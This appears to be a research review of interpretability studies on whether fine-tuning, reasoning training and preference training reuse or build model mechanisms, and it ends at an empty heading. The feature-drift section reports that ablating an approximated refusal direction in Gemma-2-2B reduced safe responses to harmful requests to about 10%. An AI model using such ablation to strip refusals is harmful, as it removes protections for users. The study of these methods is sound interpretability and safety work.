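The original mechanism did not always survive fine-tuning, and the learning rate had the largest effect on whether it did. At about a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, a simple probe could still recover the number of "a"s from inside the grammar models. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate for models that had rarely counted "b"s. In the compiled model, attention moved away from the "a"s only when the learning rate was larger and the data contained no shortcut. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as training at a rate well below that of pretraining, which is how engineers usually do it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's abilities therefore depends partly on the low learning rate.

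The grammar models that took the shortcut are a clear case of repurposing. A mechanism that formed to count "a"s was reused to answer questions about "b"s, and we know its origin because the researchers controlled the pretraining. The wrapper itself is a small new component. Describing both roles as "counting letters" would hide the change, but the model's errors on strings without the shortcut reveal it.

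Models that had counted "b"s more often in pretraining learned to count them properly unless every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut. This is closer to strengthening a mechanism than repurposing it. So the same fine-tuning data could repurpose a mechanism in one model and strengthen one in another, depending on what each model had learned in pretraining.

### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

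Llama could already answer two thirds of the questions about boxes before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms on tasks like this, but does something else when the base model performs poorly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on arithmetic tasks. The table gives its accuracy before and after training with LoRA, at the largest size they tried.

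| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9 | 97.4 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 80.5 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 96.3 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 92.8 |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0 | 98.6 |

The researchers looked for a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They treated the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and the edges are connections between them. Path patching every edge would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients:

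score = | (e_corrupted − e_clean) · average of ∇L |

Here e_clean is the value the edge carries on the original problem, and e_corrupted is the value it carries on an altered one, such as 12 − 7 instead of 12 + 7. The gradient of the loss L is averaged over five points between the two. Keeping the top 5 per cent of edges gave circuits whose faithfulness was above 70 per cent in every case and above 80 per cent for most tasks. A faithful circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes, so the base model's circuit for sums up to 500 mostly gives wrong answers.

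Wang and colleagues then measured how much the circuit changed from each checkpoint to the next:

change rate = (1/n) Σ (number changed between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit) × 100%

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. The changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two other parameter-efficient training methods, and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections to form a new circuit, in contrast to earlier findings that fine-tuning only adds components.

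Part of that contrast comes from the method. A component presumably stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so edges will tend to change more than nodes whatever training does. Every later component can already read every earlier one through the residual stream, so a "new" edge is one whose score has risen past the cut-off, not a connection that training added. The entity-tracking study compared groups of heads and did not measure how fine-tuning changed edges. Its task also differed in difficulty, so we can't tell whether the task or the unit of measurement accounts for the disagreement.

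The edge changes do seem to mark places where training has work to do. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 when they picked the five layers at random. For number sequences the figures were 92.2 and 81.7. (The method requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand to find the layers.)

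They also tested whether a model solves a two-step task using the circuits for each step. The base model correctly answered 0.9 per cent of problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The researchers merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, then compared the merged circuit's highest-scoring edges with those of the two-step circuit.

| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 edges | Among top 500 | Among top 1,000 |
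|---|---|---|---|
| Merged circuit and two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The merged circuit is at best a rough approximation of the two-step circuit, since the two share fewer than half of their top 1,000 edges. The comparisons also lack an important control because they don't test how well the circuit for multiplication alone matches the two-step circuit. Two different kinds of arithmetic share 51 of their top 100 edges, so the multiplication circuit might match nearly as well as the merged one does.

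A second test used the merged circuit to choose which five layers got extra weights. Accuracy on two-step problems was 65.5 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for layers chosen using the two-step circuit itself and 62.3 per cent for random layers. This shows that the merged circuit points to useful layers, but not that it can do the calculation. Running the merged circuit alone on two-step problems would test that more directly.

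### A circuit strengthened, corrupted and retrained

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, took a circuit that works well and trained the model both to strengthen it and to undermine it. The circuit, in GPT-2 small (144 attention heads), completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" by copying the name that has appeared only once. In the original model, the correct name's logit is on average 3.55 higher than the repeated name's.

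Fine-tuning on 6,360 sentences of this kind raised the difference to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. Most of the increase came from heads that were already in the circuit. New heads contributed 2.2 of the circuit's 11.5 after three passes and 0.41 of its 26.65 after a hundred. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing heads much more clearly here than in the entity-tracking study, where the original heads accounted for less than half of the gain. But Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small already chose the right name about 98 per cent of the time, so the training mostly made the model more confident in answers it already got right.

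Chhabra and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the heads that copy the correct name attended less to the wrong one. A backup head, which normally copies the name when the main heads are ablated, began to copy it routinely, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. This is better described as extension than exaptation, because the head does the same job in more circumstances. Oddly, heads that lower the correct name's score also became stronger.

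Less closely related training could also strengthen the circuit. A version of GPT-2 that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions had a difference of 5.39, and one fine-tuned on mathematics papers had 4.5. A version trained further on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original, at 3.46.

The researchers then damaged the circuit with corrupted sentences:

- When the sentences ended in a **random name**, the model came to give many names almost equal scores. The heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name now steered them away from both names, and the copying heads stopped copying the correct one.
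- When the sentences ended in the **repeated name**, the difference fell to −11.06 after five passes. The copying heads now copied the repeated name, the heads that had opposed the correct name opposed the repeated one, and the steering heads had almost no effect.

Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a random one made no noticeable difference.

In both damaged models, the changes were mostly within the original circuit. The copying heads in the second model are a plausible case of repurposing, because they perform the same operation but now produce the answer that the circuit used to avoid. But if their role is defined simply as copying a name, they have not been repurposed and just copy a different name.

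Retraining on correct sentences restored the original behaviour in three to five passes. The main copying head returned to its original function. The retrained models' circuits resembled the original but included some additional heads, and their faithfulness was 95 and 96 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity.

Jain and colleagues saw a similar recovery, but in their models the old mechanism had survived beneath a wrapper. In this study, the heads had changed what they attended to, so a mechanism can return quickly even if it hasn't stayed intact. The unchanged parts of the network may have made those heads the easiest place to rebuild it. The study didn't include a control model that had never had the circuit, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the earlier mechanism.

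A second circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year, followed the same pattern. After the model was trained on sentences with earlier years, most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and an MLP block that had favoured later years switched to favouring earlier ones. Retraining reversed both changes.

### Features that activate in new contexts

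An attention head is a fairly large unit, and several things can change inside its output at once. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a smaller unit, the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns many directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code. Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on six base models and then applied the same features to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time.

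Features from autoencoders trained on the base models described the chat models fairly well. Reconstruction was 7 to 8 per cent worse on the chat models with chat conversations than on the base models with ordinary text. Most of that loss came from the change of text, and only 2 to 3 per cent from the change of model. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better.

The researchers next looked at tokens for which a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way.) These made up about 13 to 17 per cent of tokens. They calculated two ratios:

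explained ratio = (error in reconstructing the chat activation) / (squared distance between the chat and base activations)

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old features captured part of what had changed. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this means the models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

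Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They count a feature as repurposed if fine-tuning systematically changes when it activates or how strongly. This definition is broader than exaptation. A feature for dangerous chemicals that activates more strongly on questions about poison has drifted, but it keeps its old role.

They tested what some drifted features do in the chat model, using Gemma-2-2B's refusal of harmful requests as a case study. They chose the 64 features whose activity in this model differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A combination of 64 features chosen the same way from the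 base model had much weaker effects, and the two sets shared only 5 features.

So features from the base model's list do contribute to refusal in the chat model, but they were selected by when they activated, not by what they did before fine-tuning. The two sets may also differ partly because base models have no chat template, so the prompts had different formats. Even the better combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained.

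The method is also biased towards finding reuse, because an autoencoder trained only on the base model can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's features. Anything new ends up in the reconstruction error. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who trained a single autoencoder on both models together did find features specific to fine-tuning, including features for using tools and apologising.

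### How the verdict depends on the unit

The changes made by fine-tuning can look small or large depending on how they are measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations never fell below 0.96. When Chopra described the same activations with features from the original model, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the model trained on logical inference. One reason is that a feature counts as inactive until it crosses a threshold, so a slight change in the direction of the activation vector can switch some features on and others off.

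The essay-marking model from earlier shows why this matters for exaptation. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the number head unchanged, but a later MLP block begins to use the head's output to mark wrong verbs. A researcher who compares heads would correctly call this change repurposing, because an old head has a new role. One who compares edges would also be right to call it construction, because the fine-tuned model has an important connection that the base model lacked.

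The choice of unit can determine, before any experiment is run, whether a fine-tuned mechanism counts as reused or new. Ordinary fine-tuning can't add an attention head, so if a mechanism is defined only as a set of heads, everything the model learns will count as reuse. Defining a mechanism by its exact weights would make everything new, because full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly. A comparison of heads is therefore informative only if it includes what the heads do, and a comparison of edges needs a standard for how much a connection must change to count as new.

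One way to handle this is to label each part separately, as Gould and Vrba did with the heron's wings and its habit of spreading them. The number head can then be an exaptation for marking errors, while the connection that recruits it is an adaptation, because fine-tuning built that connection for its current role. The counting models divide the same way, into an old counter and a new wrapper. Wang and colleagues found that edges changed more than nodes. This could fit the same description, but only if the retained components already did something useful in the base model, and the study's scores don't show what those components did there.

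## Reasoning training: backtracking, reinforcement learning and distillation

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. They often drop one line of working and try another, usually after a word such as "Wait", and researchers call this backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in a base model's residual stream that causes backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model, but not in the base model itself. This looks like an existing representation taking on a new role, and it is about as close as researchers have come to showing strict exaptation in a language model trained on ordinary text.

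### A direction that triggers backtracking

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B. The company DeepSeek had turned it into a reasoning model by distillation, which means training it to predict text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek's R1.

Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model solve 300 problems, and another language model marked the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32. They took the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence, so that they would capture what leads up to backtracking and not just the word "Wait". The direction is the difference between two averages:

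v = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation over all the sampled text)

A steering vector is a vector that induces a behaviour when added to a model's activations. Adding v to the reasoning model's activations as it generated text made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations worked about equally well, and its cosine similarity with v was about 0.74. Adding either vector to the base model's activations did not make it backtrack.

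Controls such as random noise, the average activation, and vectors computed from other kinds of step (deductions, for example) had much weaker effects on the reasoning model, though noise did make "Wait" somewhat more frequent. The vector v must work through later components, because it does not directly raise the output scores of words like "wait". Vectors from later layers do raise those scores directly, but they steer less well.

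Counting words is a crude way to measure backtracking. When the researchers read the sentences flagged by the word count, they judged about 83 per cent to be real backtracking. The language model used for grading classified a smaller share as backtracking, only 48 per cent at the strongest steering. Some of the effect may therefore be extra "Wait"s with no change of approach.

### What the direction did before

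Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction already represents some concept in the base model, but that only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking. The workshop listing for their work is titled *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, with "Mechanisms" in place of the paper's "Representations". "Representations" is the safer word, because the base model seems to lack the mechanism that turns the direction into backtracking.

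Nobody has shown what the direction did in the base model. In a blog post about the work, Ward and colleagues say that they tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, without a clear result. There are at least three possibilities:

- It had **another role**, such as tracking doubt in order to predict how a character or an author will go on. This would be exaptation.
- It had **no role** and was a by-product of something else. This would also be exaptation, of a spandrel.
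- It had **nearly the same role**. The base model learned to predict text, and some of that text contains people changing their minds. The direction might have helped to predict those changes, in which case training mostly strengthened it.

The base model's failure to backtrack is evidence against the third possibility, but not very strong, because the model may just rarely write in a style where "Wait" would fit. A fairer test would give it the first half of a reasoning model's solution and see whether adding v makes "Wait" more probable. Removing the direction from the base model and checking which predictions get worse could help distinguish between the other two possibilities.

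It is also unclear how much the reasoning model relies on the direction without steering. The direction is present in much of the model's text, including many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think the direction may be one of several signals that act together. They studied one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

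### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Engineers can also make reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the answers. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each one a score:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

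The reward Rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely. If every solution in the group is wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does at least occasionally, while distillation can train it on text it would never have written.

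Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two kinds of training in nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They tried to reproduce each reasoning model's performance by steering its base model, in four steps:

1. **Find the kinds of reasoning step.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. It had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of sentence. A language model then named the features. When they retrained one of these autoencoders five times, 93 per cent of the features matched on average.
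2. **Fit a vector for each kind.** They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions disagreed. For each kind of step, they trained a vector that would make the base model predict the reasoning model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, set the strength.
3. **Decide when to use each vector.** On a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they disagree about the next token, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activations as one kind of step.
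4. **Run the hybrid.** The base model adds the vector for that kind of step and writes the next token itself. Where the models agree, it needs no vector.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table shows the average recovery over three sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of tokens that the hybrid steered on one of those sets, MATH500.

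| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95 | 5.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81 | 4.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62 | 5.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −2 | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3 | 12.5 |
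| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 19 | 12.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 20 | 23.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20 | 22.7 |

The average is 76 per cent for reinforcement learning, and Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for distillation. The distillation figure seems to include QwQ, since the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model could already perform, and that distillation adds new kinds of step or changes the old ones.

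If this account is right, reinforcement learning is mostly not a case of exaptation, because a step that checks a result still does so after training, and the model only takes it at better moments.

### Do the vectors elicit a behaviour or install it?

Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to make the base model imitate the reasoning model. A vector in these models has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, so training it somewhat resembles a very small fine-tuning run and might give the base model a behaviour it never had. Ward and colleagues' vector was only a difference between averages, and it didn't make the base model backtrack. The hybrid also uses the reasoning model at every token, so some of its success may come from intervening at the right tokens.

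Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, where the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, and reduced recovery to 28 per cent for the larger one. These results show that the vectors and the timing of their use both matter, but vectors that installed a new behaviour would produce the same pattern.

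A better reply to the objection is that the same procedure mostly fails for distilled models. If a handful of vectors could add whatever reasoning a base model lacks, they should have worked for distilled models too. The two 32B reasoning models make a good comparison because they share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and improve on it by almost the same amount, raising accuracy on grade-school problems from about 69 per cent to 97 or 98. The hybrid reached 95.5 per cent with the vectors for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but only 78.4 per cent with those for the distilled model.

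Perhaps, though, the distilled models differ more from their base models, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text and distillation trains it on another model's. The vectors might be able to make up a small difference but not a large one, even if they install behaviour in both cases. At 32B, the hybrid had to steer about twice as many tokens for the distilled model. But the number of disagreements can't be the whole explanation, because the three smaller distilled models needed steering about as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, at 12 to 13 per cent of tokens, and their recovery was far lower.

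The number of disagreements also doesn't measure their size. The base model might have ranked the reasoning model's token second, or might have given it almost no probability. During training, the vectors for reinforcement learning reached a much lower loss than the others, which would make sense if they only had to promote tokens to which the base model already gave high probability. Distilling Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B's own solutions into a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B would test this. If the hybrid then recovered most of the gap, the low figures for distillation would be due more to R1's unfamiliar text than to distillation itself. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures may partly reflect the limits of their fitting method.

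Ward and colleagues studied R1-Distill 8B, the model with a recovery of −3 per cent. The two results are compatible. The base model has a direction that comes before backtracking, but steering the base model isn't enough to make it reason like the distilled one. Distillation may have repurposed the direction and built the mechanism that responds to it.

### Choosing among known strategies

We can be more confident that a strategy predates reinforcement learning if researchers taught it to the model themselves. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, did this with arithmetic modulo 11, using scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on worked examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning,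 or some of each, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Strategies taught | Find the result (%) | Find the start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

A random guess is right about 9 per cent of the time. The models that had only one strategy improved only on the problems it suits and never acquired the other. The model that had both initially chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem. After that, it slowly got better at carrying the strategies out. Venhoff and colleagues inferred the same pattern, but here we know what the model could do before this training. The training also clearly strengthened backward reasoning, whose accuracy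 rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the problems it suits.

Changes of this kind can affect very few tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4B Qwen base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the reinforcement-learning model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, about 90 per cent of the way to the trained model's 19.3 per cent. Making the base model begin with the single word "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent. When the researchers kept that opening and used the base model's top choice at the later disagreements, accuracy was only 14.7 per cent.

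Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so a few can redirect a whole solution. The solutions became nearly twice as long. The base model can therefore write most of a successful solution, but the borrowed tokens could still contain everything new that the trained model had learned.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by using nothing from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its method fine-tunes the base model on its own solutions, and only at points where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. The fine-tuned model matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks with far less computation. This is good evidence that much of the usual gain comes from choosing better among tokens that the base model already favours.

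Some of the measured gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on a small model's activations from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. The features that grew were mostly for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around mathematics. Adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the 17.5 per cent scored by the model after reinforcement learning. This score required answers to be in the right format, and accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

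Du and colleagues then trained the model for another 2,000 steps, and its reasoning improved somewhat, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They also looked at 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the version from before reinforcement learning solved all 29.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has the best evidence from model internals that reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms. It identifies 13 features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were close to zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and concludes that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch. But a score near zero shows only that a feature wasn't involved in reasoning, and it may have already had another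 role. The score would rise in the same way if training had adapted an existing feature for reasoning, which would be exaptation. Checking what the features responded to before reinforcement learning would show which explanation is right.

### Counting new attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new parts by comparing circuits in a small Qwen mathematics model before and after several kinds of further training. They used gradients to score the connections, as in the arithmetic study where edges changed more than nodes. The original model's circuit had 56 attention heads. The table shows how many heads in each later circuit were not in the original.

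| Further training | New heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from R1 | 32 |
| Supervised training on written solutions | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same problem set | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems | 20 |

New heads accumulated and mostly stayed during supervised training, whereas during reinforcement learning they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and supervised training add specialised heads to the existing machinery, while reinforcement learning searches for better ways to use that machinery. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat these circuits as a mechanistic explanation of why supervised training widens what a model can do and reinforcement learning narrows it.

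As with the edges in the arithmetic study, a head counts as "new" only because its score has passed a threshold. Two features of the design could also have produced the difference. Park and colleagues found the original model's circuit on text in its own style, such as "To determine the…", and the reasoning model's circuit on text like "Okay, so I have this problem", so some heads may have entered the circuit because the text was different. The learning rate was also 40 times higher in supervised training than in the main reinforcement-learning run, and Jain and colleagues' counting models showed how much that can matter. Park and colleagues tried reinforcement learning at a higher rate, but don't discuss how it affected the number of new heads. In a small Llama model, reinforcement learning also brought in many new heads.

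To test whether the new heads matter, the researchers zeroed the outputs of 5 to 10 of them in two distilled models. They did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives accuracy on two sets of competition problems.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 (%) | 1.5B, AMC (%) | 7B, AIME 2024 (%) | 7B, AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
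| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads from the original circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent is a difference of one problem. It dropped further on AIME 2025, from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent, or three problems. The 7B model solved four more problems on AIME 2024 without its new heads. It also improved when it lost either of the other two groups, which suggests that the score is noisy or that the intervention has some general effect. On AMC, removing the original heads hurt the smaller model more than removing the new ones. The experiment had no control with randomly chosen heads. On this evidence, the new heads aren't especially important to either model.

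Removing about ten of the heads that appeared in supervised training had a much larger effect, bringing every score close to zero. However, the published scores seem to come from the model before that training, since the starting accuracies match the original model's. If so, the original model already depended on these heads.

The result also depends on the kind of ablation. In a pilot test, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with their averages, which disturbs a network less than replacing them with zeros. Removing five reasoning heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50 per cent, and so did removing five original heads. The researchers preferred zeros partly because averages did not separate the groups well. They say their results show only what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off.

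The researchers changed the strength, in the original model, of the heads that appeared during reinforcement learning on grade-school problems. Making them 1.3 times as strong raised accuracy on a general mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60 per cent but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent. Halving their strength raised accuracy on the general benchmark to 63 per cent and also lowered it on AIME to 3.3 per cent. Because the two changes had similar effects, it's hard to assign these heads a role.

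Distilled models may well contain new mechanisms, as Venhoff and colleagues' low recovery suggests. The head counts add little support for this because Park and colleagues didn't test what the heads did before, so the counts are also compatible with extension and repurposing.

### Composing old skills

Reinforcement learning could also build new skills by combining ones the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two of them in a row, h(x) = g(f(x)). The model learned to solve pairs it had not practised, as well as longer chains. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a different task in which the model had learned only the separate skills. This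 transfer is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only made certain solutions the model already knew more likely.

Practice has to include combinations of skills. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions improved those functions but did not teach the model to chain them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematical skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Practice on single operations hardly helped with sequences of different operations, whereas practice on sequences improved performance on both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by joining two others raised a 4B model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent.

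Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a conflicting result. In their modular arithmetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved composition only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. They note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result and suggest that some examples of composition may be essential.

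The difference may come from the length of the problems that reinforcement learning started with. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of three to five parts and sampled eight solutions to each. If all eight are wrong, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Adding two-part problems to the reinforcement learning, but not to the worked examples, would test this explanation.

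Yuan and colleagues also criticise the common argument that reinforcement learning adds nothing new because the base model solves the same problems if it gets enough attempts, as with Du and colleagues' 29 problems. They reply that this holds only on tasks where the base model already does fairly well, so studies that use such tasks will tend to find that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has.

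The base model may already have had a general routine for chaining steps, since pretraining text is full of calculations and arguments that use one result in the next step. If so, it learned to apply that routine to new material rather than constructing a new one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model as it learned to combine given numbers into a target number. It reused parts of known solutions in arrangements it had not seen before, and it learned balanced arrangements before lopsided ones. All these studies of composition measured what models can solve, not which components they use. To tell whether the routine is new, researchers would have to find the circuit that passes the result of f to g, then check whether the model had it before reinforcement learning.

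## Toxicity, refusal and character: what behavioural training draws on

Engineers also train models to behave in certain ways, such as avoiding insults and refusing dangerous requests. This training could remove the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, build new ones that suppress them, or put existing mechanisms to new use. In an early case that researchers traced in detail, training made a model's language much less toxic but left the parts that produce toxic language almost unchanged.

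### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers. They concentrated on its MLP blocks. Each block has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The block adds this sum to the residual stream x:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

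The function f is large when x points in the same direction as the key, and near zero when it doesn't. The key therefore determines when a neuron activates, and the value vector determines what it contributes.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. They selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The examples they list lie in layers 12 to 19, and each makes a recognisable group of words more probable, such as swear words or insults about someone's intelligence. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

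They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations, one preferred (y₊) and one not (y₋). It minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the other. The preferred continuations were the non-toxic ones, and training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

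Training hardly changed the weights, and every part of the model, including the toxic vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons now activated much less. Tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the directions that activate those neurons. Much of the shift came from the many neurons that are almost inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, so a change to its value vector pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. After training, the model's most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow", although the swear word was still in the top five.

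The toxic vectors presumably formed because they helped to predict the swearing and abuse that are common in web text. They still do the same thing when they activate, so training neither strengthened nor repurposed them. Training instead added a shift that bypasses them. This shift is spread thinly through the network, whereas the models that counted letters had a small, localised wrapper. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, discourages departures from the original model.

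### How much the toxic neurons explain

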